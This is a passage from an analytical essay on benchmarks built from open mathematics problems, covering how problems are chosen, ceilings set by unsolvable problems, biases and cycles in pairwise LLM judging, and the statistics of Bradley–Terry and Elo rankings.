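This removes one source of bias, since the evaluator can't favour problems that suit a particular system. But the people who wrote the statements had already chosen which problems to include, and they weren't trying to build a test. Bloom's list gives some idea of what such a selection misses. When he chose his 65 problems, 17 had no statement in Formal Conjectures, so Epoch AI had them translated into Lean and Bloom reviewed the translations.

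It also affects what is being counted. The 353 statements include separate parts of the same problem, and variants that are easier or harder than the original. The team reported that its agent had resolved nine statements. Adamczewski and Bloom trace these to seven problems and consider four of those unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three, the agent had settled only a variant.

*OEIS Open* relies even more on convenience. Its 492 conjectures come from the same DeepMind project, which used AI to translate them from the encyclopedia's entries into Lean. The test set is large, but no mathematician picked the conjectures for their importance.

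Erdős problems are popular partly because they are convenient. Bloom had put them all in one place, and Quanta Magazine notes that most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been more accessible to language models than other areas. AI systems may therefore do worse on a test set spread evenly across mathematics.

### Choosing by points

Yao and colleagues tried to make the choice reproducible. They built a benchmark of 200 problems from OpenFrontiers and other sources, 110 of them solved during 2026 and 90 still open. A script then selected a smaller set, HQ-50, with 40 solved problems and 10 open ones, so HQ-50 mainly tests whether a system can rediscover recent results.

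The script first discards problems with doubtful Lean statements, insufficiently verified solutions or low importance scores. That leaves 55 solved problems and 48 open ones. It ranks these by points and selects from the top down, within limits such as one problem per solution paper and eight solved problems per area. These limits guard against the clustering that Bloom accepted with his seven problems on Sidon sets. Another limit caps the problems that OpenAI's models had solved at 21, so that at least 19 others remain for testing OpenAI's systems.

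Importance scores run from 1 (no discernible research motivation) to 5 (a recognised central conjecture). In an appendix, Yao and colleagues describe the scores as a curator's judgements and "not expert consensus". They don't say whether the curator was a person or a language model. Another appendix lists their main uses of AI agents, including finding candidate problems and writing and reviewing the Lean statements, but doesn't mention scoring. The scores therefore can't serve as a human standard for testing a model's opinions about importance.

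The scores also don't separate the problems much. All 200 problems scored 3, 4 or 5, and 78 received the top score of 5. A problem normally needs at least a 4 to enter HQ-50, and 172 of the 200 meet that requirement.

In the points ranking, a problem rated 5 for importance gets two more points than one rated 4. A problem solved after 1 July 2026 also gets two more points than one solved before April. If two problems are otherwise alike, a central conjecture rated 5 and solved in February therefore ties with a problem rated 4 and solved in August. The ranking clearly doesn't order problems by importance, though favoring recent solutions is useful for a test of rediscovery because fewer models have seen them.

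The script gives an open problem an extra point if a single finite object, such as a counterexample, would settle it in one direction. This is true of 38 of the 90 open problems in the pool (42%), but of 8 of the 10 in HQ-50. So although HQ-50 accepts general proofs, its few open problems are mostly the kind that suits a verifier.

### Problems that have no answer

A problem can be open because the thing it asks for doesn't exist. Epoch AI tried to avoid this in FrontierMath: Open Problems by leaving out problems that mathematicians generally believe have no solution. It aimed for problems that the contributor thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, though contributors were often very unsure. Based on rough guesses about each problem, Epoch AI estimates that the share of the set that can't be solved in the required form is very likely at least 10% and probably less than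 40%.

This can happen because the object does not exist, or because it exists but is too large for the verifier to check. In September 2026 Epoch AI removed a problem for the second reason, because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed.

Unsolvable problems lower the maximum score. If a share *u* of 50 problems has no acceptable solution, a perfect system solves 50 × (1 − *u*) of them. The table also shows how this lower maximum affects a hypothetical system that solves 15.

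| Share with no solution | Most that any system can solve | Solve rate of a system that solves 15 | Its rate on the solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 of 50 | 30% | 33% |
| 20% | 40 of 50 | 30% | 38% |
| 40% | 30 of 50 | 30% | 50% |

A perfect system would thus solve between 30 and 45 problems and score 60% to 90%. A system that scored 30% might have solved between a third and half of the solvable problems. We can't narrow that range without knowing how many of the problems are impossible, and nobody knows which ones are.

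The ceiling also falls over time if evaluators remove solved problems, as Epoch AI does. Suppose that 10 of the 50 problems have no solution, and that people and AI systems solve 20 of the rest. Of the 30 that remain, a third are impossible, so a perfect system could now solve only 67%, down from 80% at the start. A run of failures might then mean that the remaining problems are very hard, or that few solvable ones are left. For this benchmark, Epoch AI sensibly reports which tiers AI has solved problems in, rather than percentage scores.

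HorizonMath has the same difficulty. An integral may have no exact formula in the permitted functions, though permitting more functions might make the problem solvable. A published record may already be the best possible, even though nobody has proved it.

FrontierMath Erdős removes most of this ceiling by accepting a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. If a conjecture wrongly says that a certain object exists, a verifier that checks candidate objects can only keep rejecting them. In Lean, a system can get full credit by proving that no such object exists, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess in advance whether the conjecture is true. HQ-50 similarly requires the system to answer yes-or-no questions and prove its answers.

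A few problems might still be impossible. A statement can be independent of the axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation follows from them. This happens with Erdős problems. *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026) lists "independent" among the statuses in the database behind Bloom's site. Even if a proof exists, it may be too long for any system to find and write out for $300.

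Accepting disproofs also makes errors in the Lean statements more harmful. If someone mistranslates a true conjecture into a false statement, the problem is impossible in a test that accepts only proofs but may be very easy in one that accepts disproofs, as with the flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

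## Asking language models which problem matters more

A few mathematicians can review several dozen problems for a benchmark, but ranking more than a thousand is harder because nobody knows every field well enough to compare them all. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead uses language models to compare the problems two at a time. This is the "top 500" that Leech and colleagues compared with OpenAI's October results.

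### The ProofAtlas list

The home page of ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematical research, credits all nine of its featured results to Lech Mazur, so he probably runs the ranking too. The ranking's latest known edition is dated 6 October 2026, the day of OpenAI's release. Ranks stay fixed within an edition, so this one doesn't reflect anything proved since, including the Riemann hypothesis.

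The pool contains 1,273 "targets", each a specific mathematical question, and the list shows the top 500. Of those 500, 117 are in number theory and arithmetic geometry, 73 in geometry and topology, and 57 in theoretical computer science. Only 34 are in combinatorics and discrete geometry, which feature heavily in tests built on Erdős problems.

ProofAtlas names six considerations that make up importance:

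- the significance of a resolution
- how central the problem is to its field
- its reach across other fields
- its scholarly and historical fame
- its broader recognition
- its scientific or practical impact

The site's explanation gives no weights for the six, so a reader can't tell how much a high rank owes to fame.

A special case or generalisation of a ranked problem can have its own rank if it has independent mathematical standing. ProofAtlas groups closely related questions into families, such as five on separating classical complexity classes, but being in a family doesn't lower a problem's score, and any number of members can appear. ProofAtlas checks for crowding partly with a version of the ranking that keeps only the highest-ranked member of each family. Problems in different families can still imply one another, so a single proof may settle several entries.

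ProofAtlas describes its ranking as a model-based assessment, not an expert consensus or a forecast of which problems will be solved next, and warns that nearby ranks can be uncertain. It labels 238 of the 500 problems "open" and another 243 open with some subcases solved. The remaining 19 have a disputed or unreviewed claim of a solution, or only a conditional rank. Only 148 entries have a separately dated note on their status, so the list is no better than similar pools as a guide to which problems are still open.

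### From prompt to verdict

ProofAtlas only outlines its comparisons, but *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, presented at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference) includes the full prompt used to compare research papers. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and select only one of two papers, then provides each paper's title, abstract, captions and main text. The model must write a short review of each paper, considering novelty, significance, clarity, methodology and practical implications, and then name its choice.

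A program saves a judge's choice between two items as three values: the first item, the second item, and a 1 if the first won or a 0 if the second did. If the items were open problems, a judge that chose Goldbach's conjecture over the Hadwiger–Nelson problem would produce the record (Goldbach, Hadwiger–Nelson, 1). This is a pairwise judgement, and a ranking program needs thousands of them. The program ignores the written reviews, so the record leaves out how strong the preference was and the reasons for it.

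Researchers can record how strongly a model prefers one option, as well as which option it picks. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had language models compare chatbots' answers to the same instruction. They recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer's label, which distinguishes a 51% preference from a 99% one.

Scoring each problem would take far fewer questions than comparing every pair, since 1,273 problems form 809,628 pairs. But a judge giving scores has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7, and apply the same standard to number theory as to fluid dynamics. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to rate papers from 1 to 10, most of the ratings were 6 or 7. People's ratings can cluster too. Open Problem Garden, a website that collects unsolved problems, shows importance in stars, and five of the seven logic problems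 at the top of its listing have two stars. A comparison makes the judge choose between two problems that would otherwise get the same score.

It also forces a choice where there may be no real difference, which is one reason the verdicts can be unreliable.

### Order, wording and length

A language model may favour a problem because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a model would choose problem A over problem B 60% of the time if order had no effect, and that being shown first adds 15 percentage points to either problem's chances. A then wins 75% of the time when it comes first, but only 45% when B does. An evaluator who always shows B first will conclude that B is slightly more important. Averaging the results from the two orders gives the original 60%.

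Xu and colleagues found that, for stronger judges, asking in both orders reduced order bias more than choosing an order at random, with reductions of 17% to 44%. Zhang and colleagues compared every pair in both orders for their two smaller conferences. For a conference with 198 papers, this took 198 × 197 = 39,006 calls to the model. For the larger conferences, they sampled pairs at random, so order effects could average out over the whole ranking but not within each pair. ProofAtlas's explanation of its method doesn't mention presentation order.

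Rewording the instructions seems to help less. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on improving the training data of LLM judges, reports that Xu and colleagues tried six prompt templates to make verdicts more consistent, with limited success. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young worded each question four ways, presented the items in both orders and labelled them at random. Within each combination of wording and order, every model still made inconsistent choices for every set of items. Differences in the instructions therefore can't fully explain the inconsistency, though they may still change individual verdicts.

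The description of each problem could matter more. ProofAtlas has one entry titled "Collatz conjecture" and another whose much longer title begins "Coding Theory and Combinatorics Problem CC-6". The second sounds like a worksheet exercise, although it is a classic question about finite geometries. If the judges see these titles, the second problem could lose some comparisons because of its awkward title. An evaluator could test this by renaming the problem and asking the judges again.

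Length is a related risk. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for longer text among the known failings of LLM judges. A famous problem has more history to summarise, so its description will tend to be longer unless someone trims it. A preference for length would then favour famous problems even if the judge gave fame no weight.

### Repeats and cycles

A model may rank the same problems differently on a second run, even when the wording of the prompt is unchanged. Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five problems form ten pairs, so if two rankings order two of those pairs differently, τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

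Verdicts can also contradict one another within a run. In a cycle, the judge chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so no ranking of the three problems agrees with all the verdicts. Pokharel and colleagues note that cycles and disagreement between runs are separate failings. A judge that put the problems in a new random order for each run and answered by that order would never produce a cycle, but its ranking would change from run to run. Another judge might repeat the same cycle in every run.

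Researchers tested language models on real decisions about who should get homelessness services or emergency care first. They measured how repeatable the models' rankings were and how often their comparisons formed cycles, such as putting A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Of three models, Llama always had the fewest cycles, Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings, and DeepSeek was often in between on both measures. In simulations, collecting more comparisons made the rankings more repeatable but didn't change the expected rate of cycles, so a repeatable ranking can still depend on contradictory comparisons.

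Xu and colleagues counted cycles among three chatbots' answers to each instruction. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset for judging long answers to questions, reports cycle rates for three other judges. For comparison, a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts on three pairs are cycles.

| Judge | Items compared | Cycles |
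|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers from chatbots of clearly different quality | 4.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers from chatbots of similar quality | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The same sets of chatbots, and two mixed sets | 21–23% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers to questions | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers to questions | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers to questions | 15.3% |
| Coin tosses | Anything | 25% |

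GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance by this measure. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones and that its choices mostly reflected its biases. Current models may well be more consistent than these older ones, but they are probably still less consistent when the options are similar in quality. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are to be expected whenever the alternatives are nearly equal. Many neighbouring problems on a list of 500 important ones will be nearly equal in importance.

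Random error doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency, though. Suppose each problem had one fixed score and the judge's errors were random. If the judge picked A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, and nearly always found larger violations of this rule than random errors could explain. When asked which of two people a runaway car should hit, one model chose to hit an athlete rather than an executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

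Their explanation is that a model's choices often behave like a mixture of several internally consistent orderings, so consecutive answers may follow different ones. For Gemma 4 31B, one ordering was enough for the moral dilemmas, but about three were needed for the jokes.

When it takes several orderings to describe a model's answers, the cause can be patchy knowledge as well as mixed values. Some models' answers about city populations also took three or more orderings to describe, even though only one ordering is correct. For the importance of open problems, we expect both causes.

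### When a criterion mixes fame with consequence

A judge can produce a cycle without making any mistake if the criterion has several parts. Suppose three parts of a criterion for importance rank three hypothetical problems as follows.

| Part of the criterion | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for mathematics | A | B | C |
| Fame | B | C | A |
| Practical impact | C | A | B |

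Suppose problem A beats B on consequences and practical impact, B beats C on consequences and fame, and C beats A on fame and practical impact. A judge that favors the problem ahead on most of these criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Asking again or reversing the order of the problems won't remove this cycle.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found many such cycles in rankings that combined AI models' accuracy with measures of efficiency, and *Back to Blackwell* (2026) describes them as common when LLM judges weigh several objectives. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes cleaning up judges' verdicts by removing cycles, but notes that this may discard valid preferences when the cycles are genuine.

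Agreement between judges can be just as misleading. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 5, for example, the sequence is 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. It is famous because anyone can understand it. The Beilinson–Soulé vanishing conjecture, which is also on the ProofAtlas list, is a technical statement that few people outside its area have heard of. Suppose that two judges privately rated them like this, with the numbers invented for illustration:

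| | Fame | Consequences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: Collatz | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Judge 1: Beilinson–Soulé | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Judge 2: Collatz | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Judge 2: Beilinson–Soulé | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Both judges chose Collatz, so the program recorded identical verdicts. But Judge 1 chose it for its fame, though it thought the other problem had greater consequences. Judge 2 thought the two problems were equally famous and chose Collatz for its consequences. If the evaluator had asked only about consequences, the judges would have disagreed. Their unanimous verdict is therefore no evidence of which problem would do more for mathematics.

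Two of ProofAtlas' six considerations, fame and broader recognition, are about how well known a problem is. That is legitimate for a list of important problems, provided that readers know about it. A bigger concern is that fame may also affect how the language model judging the problems assesses the other four. A model learns what a problem is connected to largely from what people have written, and people have written far more about famous problems, often repeating that they are important. An obscure problem with equally large consequences may have only a few technical papers about it. Fame could therefore raise a problem's ranking both directly and by making the problem seem more significant or central.

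Consistency checks won't reveal a bias toward better-known problems, because a judge that always chose the better-known problem could give the same ranking every time, with no cycles. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a perfectly consistent bias.

An evaluator also can't look up which problem matters more, because even mathematicians may not know yet. According to the commentary on Epoch AI's open problems, the importance of a solution can take years or decades to become clear. Published papers are easier to study because their citations provide at least a rough record of their later influence.

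### What happened when models compared research papers

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare papers from the 7,158 submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. They then selected the top-ranked papers, as many as the conference had accepted, and looked up how often other researchers had cited them.

| How the papers were chosen | Average citations |
|---|---|
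| At random | 8.56 |
| GPT-4o mini, by rating each paper | 11.41 |
| GPT-4o mini, by comparing pairs, with the reviewers' mix of fields | 18.97 |
| Human reviewers | 19.36 |
| GPT-4o mini, by comparing pairs | 20.00 |

Two other models did almost as well by comparing pairs. The papers that Gemini 2.0 Flash chose averaged 18.3 citations, and Claude 3 Haiku's averaged 16.8.

This is good evidence that comparing can work much better than rating, but the two methods didn't use the same number of model calls. Each rating combined three reviews and a summary, or about 29,000 calls for the whole conference. The pairwise method did little better than chance with 1,000 comparisons, and levelled off only after more than 100,000. Some of its advantage may come from asking more questions. But more ratings might not have helped much if nearly all of them were still 6 or 7.

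It is less clear that the model recognised good research. Citations depend partly on how popular a topic is, so a judge that favours popular topics will do well by this measure even if it can't assess quality. When Zhang and colleagues made the model accept the same mix of fields as the human reviewers, its papers averaged slightly fewer citations than theirs. They also point out an opposite bias, in favour of the human reviewers' choices, because acceptance itself makes a paper more visible.

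The model and the reviewers mostly chose different papers. The model accepted 41% of the papers that the reviewers accepted. Zhang and colleagues consider this roughly equal to the agreement in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, where a second committee accepted 48% of the papers that the first had accepted. That comparison seems too generous to the model. The conference accepted 31% of its submissions, so a random selection of the same size would have included 31% of the reviewers' choices, only ten percentage points less than the model's share. The model also rejected 41 of the 86 papers that the reviewers had picked for talks, the highest category.

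Three differences between the model's choices and the reviewers' bear on a ranking of open problems:

- **Theory did badly.** The model accepted 12% of the papers on learning theory, while the reviewers accepted 50%. In robotics it accepted 56% and they accepted 32%.
- **Unusual topics did badly.** The model's top papers had abstracts more like others at the same conference than the reviewers' top papers did. The difference was statistically significant at three of five conferences.
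- **Prominent institutions did well.** Ten institutions produced 37% of the model's top papers at ICLR 2024, compared with 27% of the reviewers'. At ICLR 2023 the figures were 44% and 27%.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias against theory. One is that language models struggle with difficult mathematics, which is much less true now than it was of GPT-4o mini. The other is that the models' training text contains a lot of practical material, which could still affect a comparison between a problem in pure mathematics and one with obvious applications.

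The preference for prominent institutions is harder to explain, because the prompt had no field for authors or affiliations. The model may have favoured topics or writing styles common at those institutions. It may also have recognised some of the papers, especially the older ones, from its training data. Removing the name of a famous open problem might likewise not remove the effect of its fame, since any capable model will recognise the Riemann hypothesis from its statement.

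### Why use language models anyway

The obvious reason to use language models is that they can compare far more pairs of problems than experts can. An expert who spent one minute on each of the 809,628 pairs in the ProofAtlas pool would need about 13,500 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work. Zhang and colleagues estimate that three million comparisons of whole papers cost them about $1,350. Stronger models cost more, but problem statements are much shorter than papers.

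Experts are also a less reliable standard than they may seem. The second NeurIPS committee rejected more than half of the papers that the first accepted, even though both worked within a single field. Members of Epoch AI's editorial board had doubts about some of its problems. A panel ranking all of mathematics would have to compare problems that most of its members had never studied. But experts who disagree can explain their reasons, and a specialist can point out a consequence that the others missed. A program that keeps only a 1 or a 0 discards those explanations.

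The best argument for the method is that an evaluator can repeat it with one thing changed. ProofAtlas publishes its criterion and a downloadable ranking, so someone with the same judges and problems could remove fame and recognition from the criterion, rerun the comparisons and see which problems drop. A large drop would show that a problem had ranked higher because it was well known. If the ranking barely changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the judges might still be using fame to estimate everything else. Asking them about little-known problems whose consequences specialists have already worked out would help to settle this, and would need only a few experts.

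## Turning comparisons into a ranking

Turning thousands of pairwise judgements into a ranking requires a way to combine them, because some contradict one another and the judges may never have compared most of the pairs. ProofAtlas explains only that it uses a "reliability-weighted model". The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score and uses the scores of any two items to calculate the chance that one beats the other. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

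### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each problem *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that the odds of *i* beating *j* are *s*ᵢ to *s*ⱼ. If Goldbach's conjecture has strength 3 and the Hadwiger–Nelson problem has strength 1, judges should choose Goldbach three times out of four. In general:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose judges choose A over B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B over C 70% of the time (odds of 2.33 to 1). The odds that they choose A over C are then 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1, or a 78% chance. Bradley–Terry is stricter than the rule that Chawla and colleagues tested, which requires only that judges choose A over C at least 70% of the time.

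It is often easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, *u*ᵢ = log *s*ᵢ, which we can call the score. The chance of winning then depends only on the difference between two scores, through the logistic function:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ))

| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scoring problem wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
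| 3 | 95% |

Adding 5 to every score changes none of these chances, so a score means nothing on its own. Programs usually fix the scale by making the scores sum to zero.

A program fits the scores by maximum likelihood, which means it looks for the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Suppose A beat B in 7 of 10 comparisons. If A's true chance of winning were 50%, the probability of that exact series of results would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010. If it were 70%, the probability would be 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022, the highest for any value. With many problems, the program adjusts all the scores together. The fit is best when each problem's expected number of wins, given its opponents, equals its actual number.

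The model assumes that one number per problem is enough to describe how the problems compare. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own win probability, but the model describes them all with *n* − 1 numbers. For ProofAtlas' 1,273 problems, 1,272 numbers describe 809,628 pairs. This is why the method can work with limited data, but it is accurate only if the judges behave as though importance were a single quantity.

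### How a ranking hides a cycle

Suppose judges compare three problems, ten times per pair. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3, and C beats A 6–4. A has 7 + 4 = 11 wins, B has 3 + 7 = 10, and C has 3 + 6 = 9. The Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C, so A ranks first and C last, although the judges preferred C to A.

| Pair | What the judges did | What the fitted model predicts |
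|---|---|---|
| A against B | A won 70% | A wins 53% |
| B against C | B won 70% | B wins 53% |
| A against C | A won 40% | A wins 57% |

The model gets A's total of 11 wins right, predicting 5.3 against B and 5.7 against C. But it is wrong about every pair, and it gives A its best chance against C, the only problem that beat A.

The cycle might only be noise. If a single scale described these judges perfectly, a mismatch this large would still occur about one time in 15. With 100 comparisons per pair and the same percentages, it would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The fitting program returns the order A, B, C in both cases, so a reader who sees only the ranking can't tell which case produced it.

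### Win counts and Elo ratings

A simpler method is to rank problems by the share of comparisons they won. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) discusses a result showing that this gives the same order as a standard Bradley–Terry fit when every pair counts equally. The two methods can give different orders when problems are compared with different sets of other problems.

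Suppose D won half of its comparisons against problems of strength 4, and E won 60% against problems of strength 1. E ranks higher by share of wins, but Bradley–Terry gives D a strength of 4 and E a strength of 1.5, so D would have a 73% chance of beating E. The main reason to fit a model is to adjust for the strength of opponents in this way.

Elo ratings, best known from chess, use the same formula on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. But an Elo program goes through the results one at a time. After each comparison, it changes both ratings by a constant, K, multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected results. If K is 32 and two problems have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

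The order of the results therefore affects the ranking. For example, three problems start at 1,000 points each, and A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A. C finishes first with 1,000.8 points, B has 1,000.7, and A is last with 998.5. If B's win over C comes first instead and A's win over B comes last, A finishes first and B last. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score regardless of the order.

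Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for chess players, whose ability changes, but little sense for open problems, whose importance doesn't change during a run. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, also began with Elo. According to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), it switched to Bradley–Terry for better statistical estimates. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that the site, now called LMArena, still converts its scores to Elo's range, so they can be mistaken for Elo ratings.

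### How many comparisons it takes to separate two problems

A score gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring problem a 55% chance of winning a comparison. If judges compare the pair *n* times, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 2/√*n*, as long as the chances are near even. With 25 comparisons it is 0.4, twice the gap. The lower-scoring problem would have about a 31% chance of winning most of those 25 comparisons. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 400 comparisons of that pair.

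Neighbouring problems in a long ranking usually have scores much less than 0.2 apart. If the scores of 1,273 problems were evenly spaced from −3 to 3, the top problem would beat the bottom one 99.8% of the time, but neighbours would be only about 0.005 apart, and a gap of 0.2 would cover about 42 places. Judges would have to compare two neighbours about 700,000 times to separate their scores by two standard errors.

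These figures are also correct only if the verdicts are independent. Asking one language model about the same pair 400 times doesn't produce 400 independent verdicts, because the model may make the same mistake each time.

### Ranking problems that judges never compared

Unless the number of comparisons is enormous, most pairs are compared rarely or never, so their order depends on indirect evidence. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat D, that is some evidence that A would beat D, but each link adds error. A chain of four links, with 25 near-even comparisons in each, has a standard error of 0.8 in log-odds.

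But many chains of comparisons usually link two problems, and the model combines them all. If judges compared each of the 1,273 problems about 800 times with randomly chosen others, and most of the comparisons were close, the estimated gap between any two problems would have a standard error of about 0.1. That would take roughly half a million comparisons, fewer than one per pair. Zhang and colleagues' ranking of research papers levelled off once the model had compared roughly 0.4% of the possible pairs.

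Just connecting all the problems takes very little data. For randomly drawn pairs, Fang and colleagues give a threshold that works out to an average of about seven opponents per problem in a pool of 1,273. Sparse data does more harm when the comparisons are unevenly spread.

Suppose the judges mostly compared number theory problems with each other and computer science problems with each other, and made only ten comparisons between the two groups. If number theory problems won seven of the ten, and the problems involved were typical of their groups, the model would place number theory about 0.85 higher, with a standard error of about 0.7. Reversing one of those seven verdicts would reduce the difference to 0.41. That would move every computer science problem by 0.44 relative to every number theory problem, or more than 90 places on the evenly spaced scale. The order within each group could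 still be very precise.

If two groups of problems are never compared with each other, the model can't place one group relative to the other. It also fails if every comparison between them goes the same way. Fang and colleagues cite a result from 1957 that finite, unique scores exist only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If the Riemann hypothesis won all of its comparisons, for instance, raising its score would always improve the fit, so the score would grow without limit. Programs often prevent this by penalising extreme scores, but the size of the top problem's lead then depends partly on the penalty the programmer chose.

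### How the choice of opponents changes the order

A comparison provides the most information when both problems are equally likely to win. If one problem has a 95% chance of winning, the comparison provides only about a fifth as much, so an evaluator can save money by comparing problems with similar scores.

This is safe if a single scale describes the judges well. If it doesn't, the choice of pairs can determine the ranking. In the cycle example, suppose the evaluator had compared A and C 30 times instead of 10, and C had again won 60%. A would have won 19 of its 40 comparisons, B 10 of 20, and C 21 of 40. The Bradley–Terry order would be C, B, A, the reverse of the original, although the judges' preferences hadn't changed.

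Adding a near-duplicate to the pool can have a similar effect. With ten comparisons per pair again, we could add C′, a rewording of C that has the same results against A and B and ties 5–5 with C.

| Problem | Wins before adding C′ | Wins after adding C′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 of 20 | 15 of 30 |
| B | 10 of 20 | 17 of 30 |
| C | 9 of 20 | 14 of 30 |
| C′ | – | 14 of 30 |

B now ranks first, because it does well against C and there are two copies of C to beat.

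Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit, with a penalty on extreme scores, has this weakness in general. They also demonstrate it with GPT-4o mini, which wrote descriptions of Paris and then played three types of reader who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The fit gave descriptions about romance the highest scores, but when they added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art scored highest. Their remedy gives an item less weight if the pool contains similar ones, and it kept the scores nearly the same when the copies were added. They don't claim to know how common the problem is in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports simulations in which adding eight clones to a pool of eight AI agents also generally increased the error of the rankings.

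On a list of open problems, a conjecture and its special cases could act as near-duplicates. ProofAtlas, for example, has five entries on separating classical complexity classes. If judges treated them almost identically, a problem that usually beat them would get five wins for what is in effect one preference. The site has a check that keeps only the top member of each family. This check could detect the problem, but only if the program refits the scores without the other members. Deleting them from the finished list would leave the extra wins in the remaining entries' scores.

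### The line at rank 500

The scores have no natural cutoff for a list. On the evenly spaced scale, about 85 problems would have scores within 0.2 of the line between ranks 500 and 501. The real number could easily be higher, because scores often bunch near the middle and 500 is not far from the middle of 1,273.

A problem in that band may be on the list because of a few verdicts that could have gone either way, which can affect a count of solved problems in the "top 500". Counting solved problems in the top 400 and top 600 as well would show how much the result depends on the cutoff.

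### Whether the choice of algorithm matters

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, ACL 2025) applied four ranking algorithms to the same human judgements of chatbots: Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko (a version of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is), and a Markov chain method, in which imaginary walkers move between models and tend to go towards the winners.

One of the two datasets, Chatbot Arena, had 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, spread very unevenly, with between 954 and 30,416 per model. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with between 501 and 529 per model.

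The table shows two tests. For the first, the researchers found cases where one model beat a second and the second beat a third, then checked how often the final ranking kept all three in that order. No ranking can score 100% if some results form cycles. For the second, they fitted each algorithm to 75% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Algorithm | Orders kept, Arena | Orders kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
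|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

All four algorithms predicted about equally well on the evenly spread SLAM data. On the uneven Arena data, some predicted better than others, and no algorithm did best on both tests. The rankings also agreed less on Arena, where the lowest correlation was 0.74, between Elo and the Markov chain. The same two had a correlation of 0.89 on SLAM.

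Elo predicted best on the Arena data, but Daynauth and colleagues recommend against it because its results depended heavily on K and its rankings remained unstable even when they averaged over more than 1,000 random orders of the comparisons. They prefer Glicko for large, uneven datasets, because Bradley–Terry did badly on models with lopsided records. GPT-4 Turbo had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, and Bradley–Terry's prediction score for it was 0.82, compared with 0.95 for Elo. A list of open problems would have the same problem at the top, where a few famous entries win nearly every comparison.

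With enough evenly spread data, the choice of ranking algorithm hardly matters. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) had 20 models attempt every question in four mathematics competitions 80 times, then ranked the models with 72 methods. The rankings agreed closely with a ranking by average accuracy, with a mean Kendall's τ between 0.93 and 0.95. Depending on the competition, 19 to 34 methods gave exactly the same order. However, the models' answers could be marked right or wrong and every model attempted every question, whereas a ranking of importance from sparse comparisons has neither advantage.

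### When two votes change the leader

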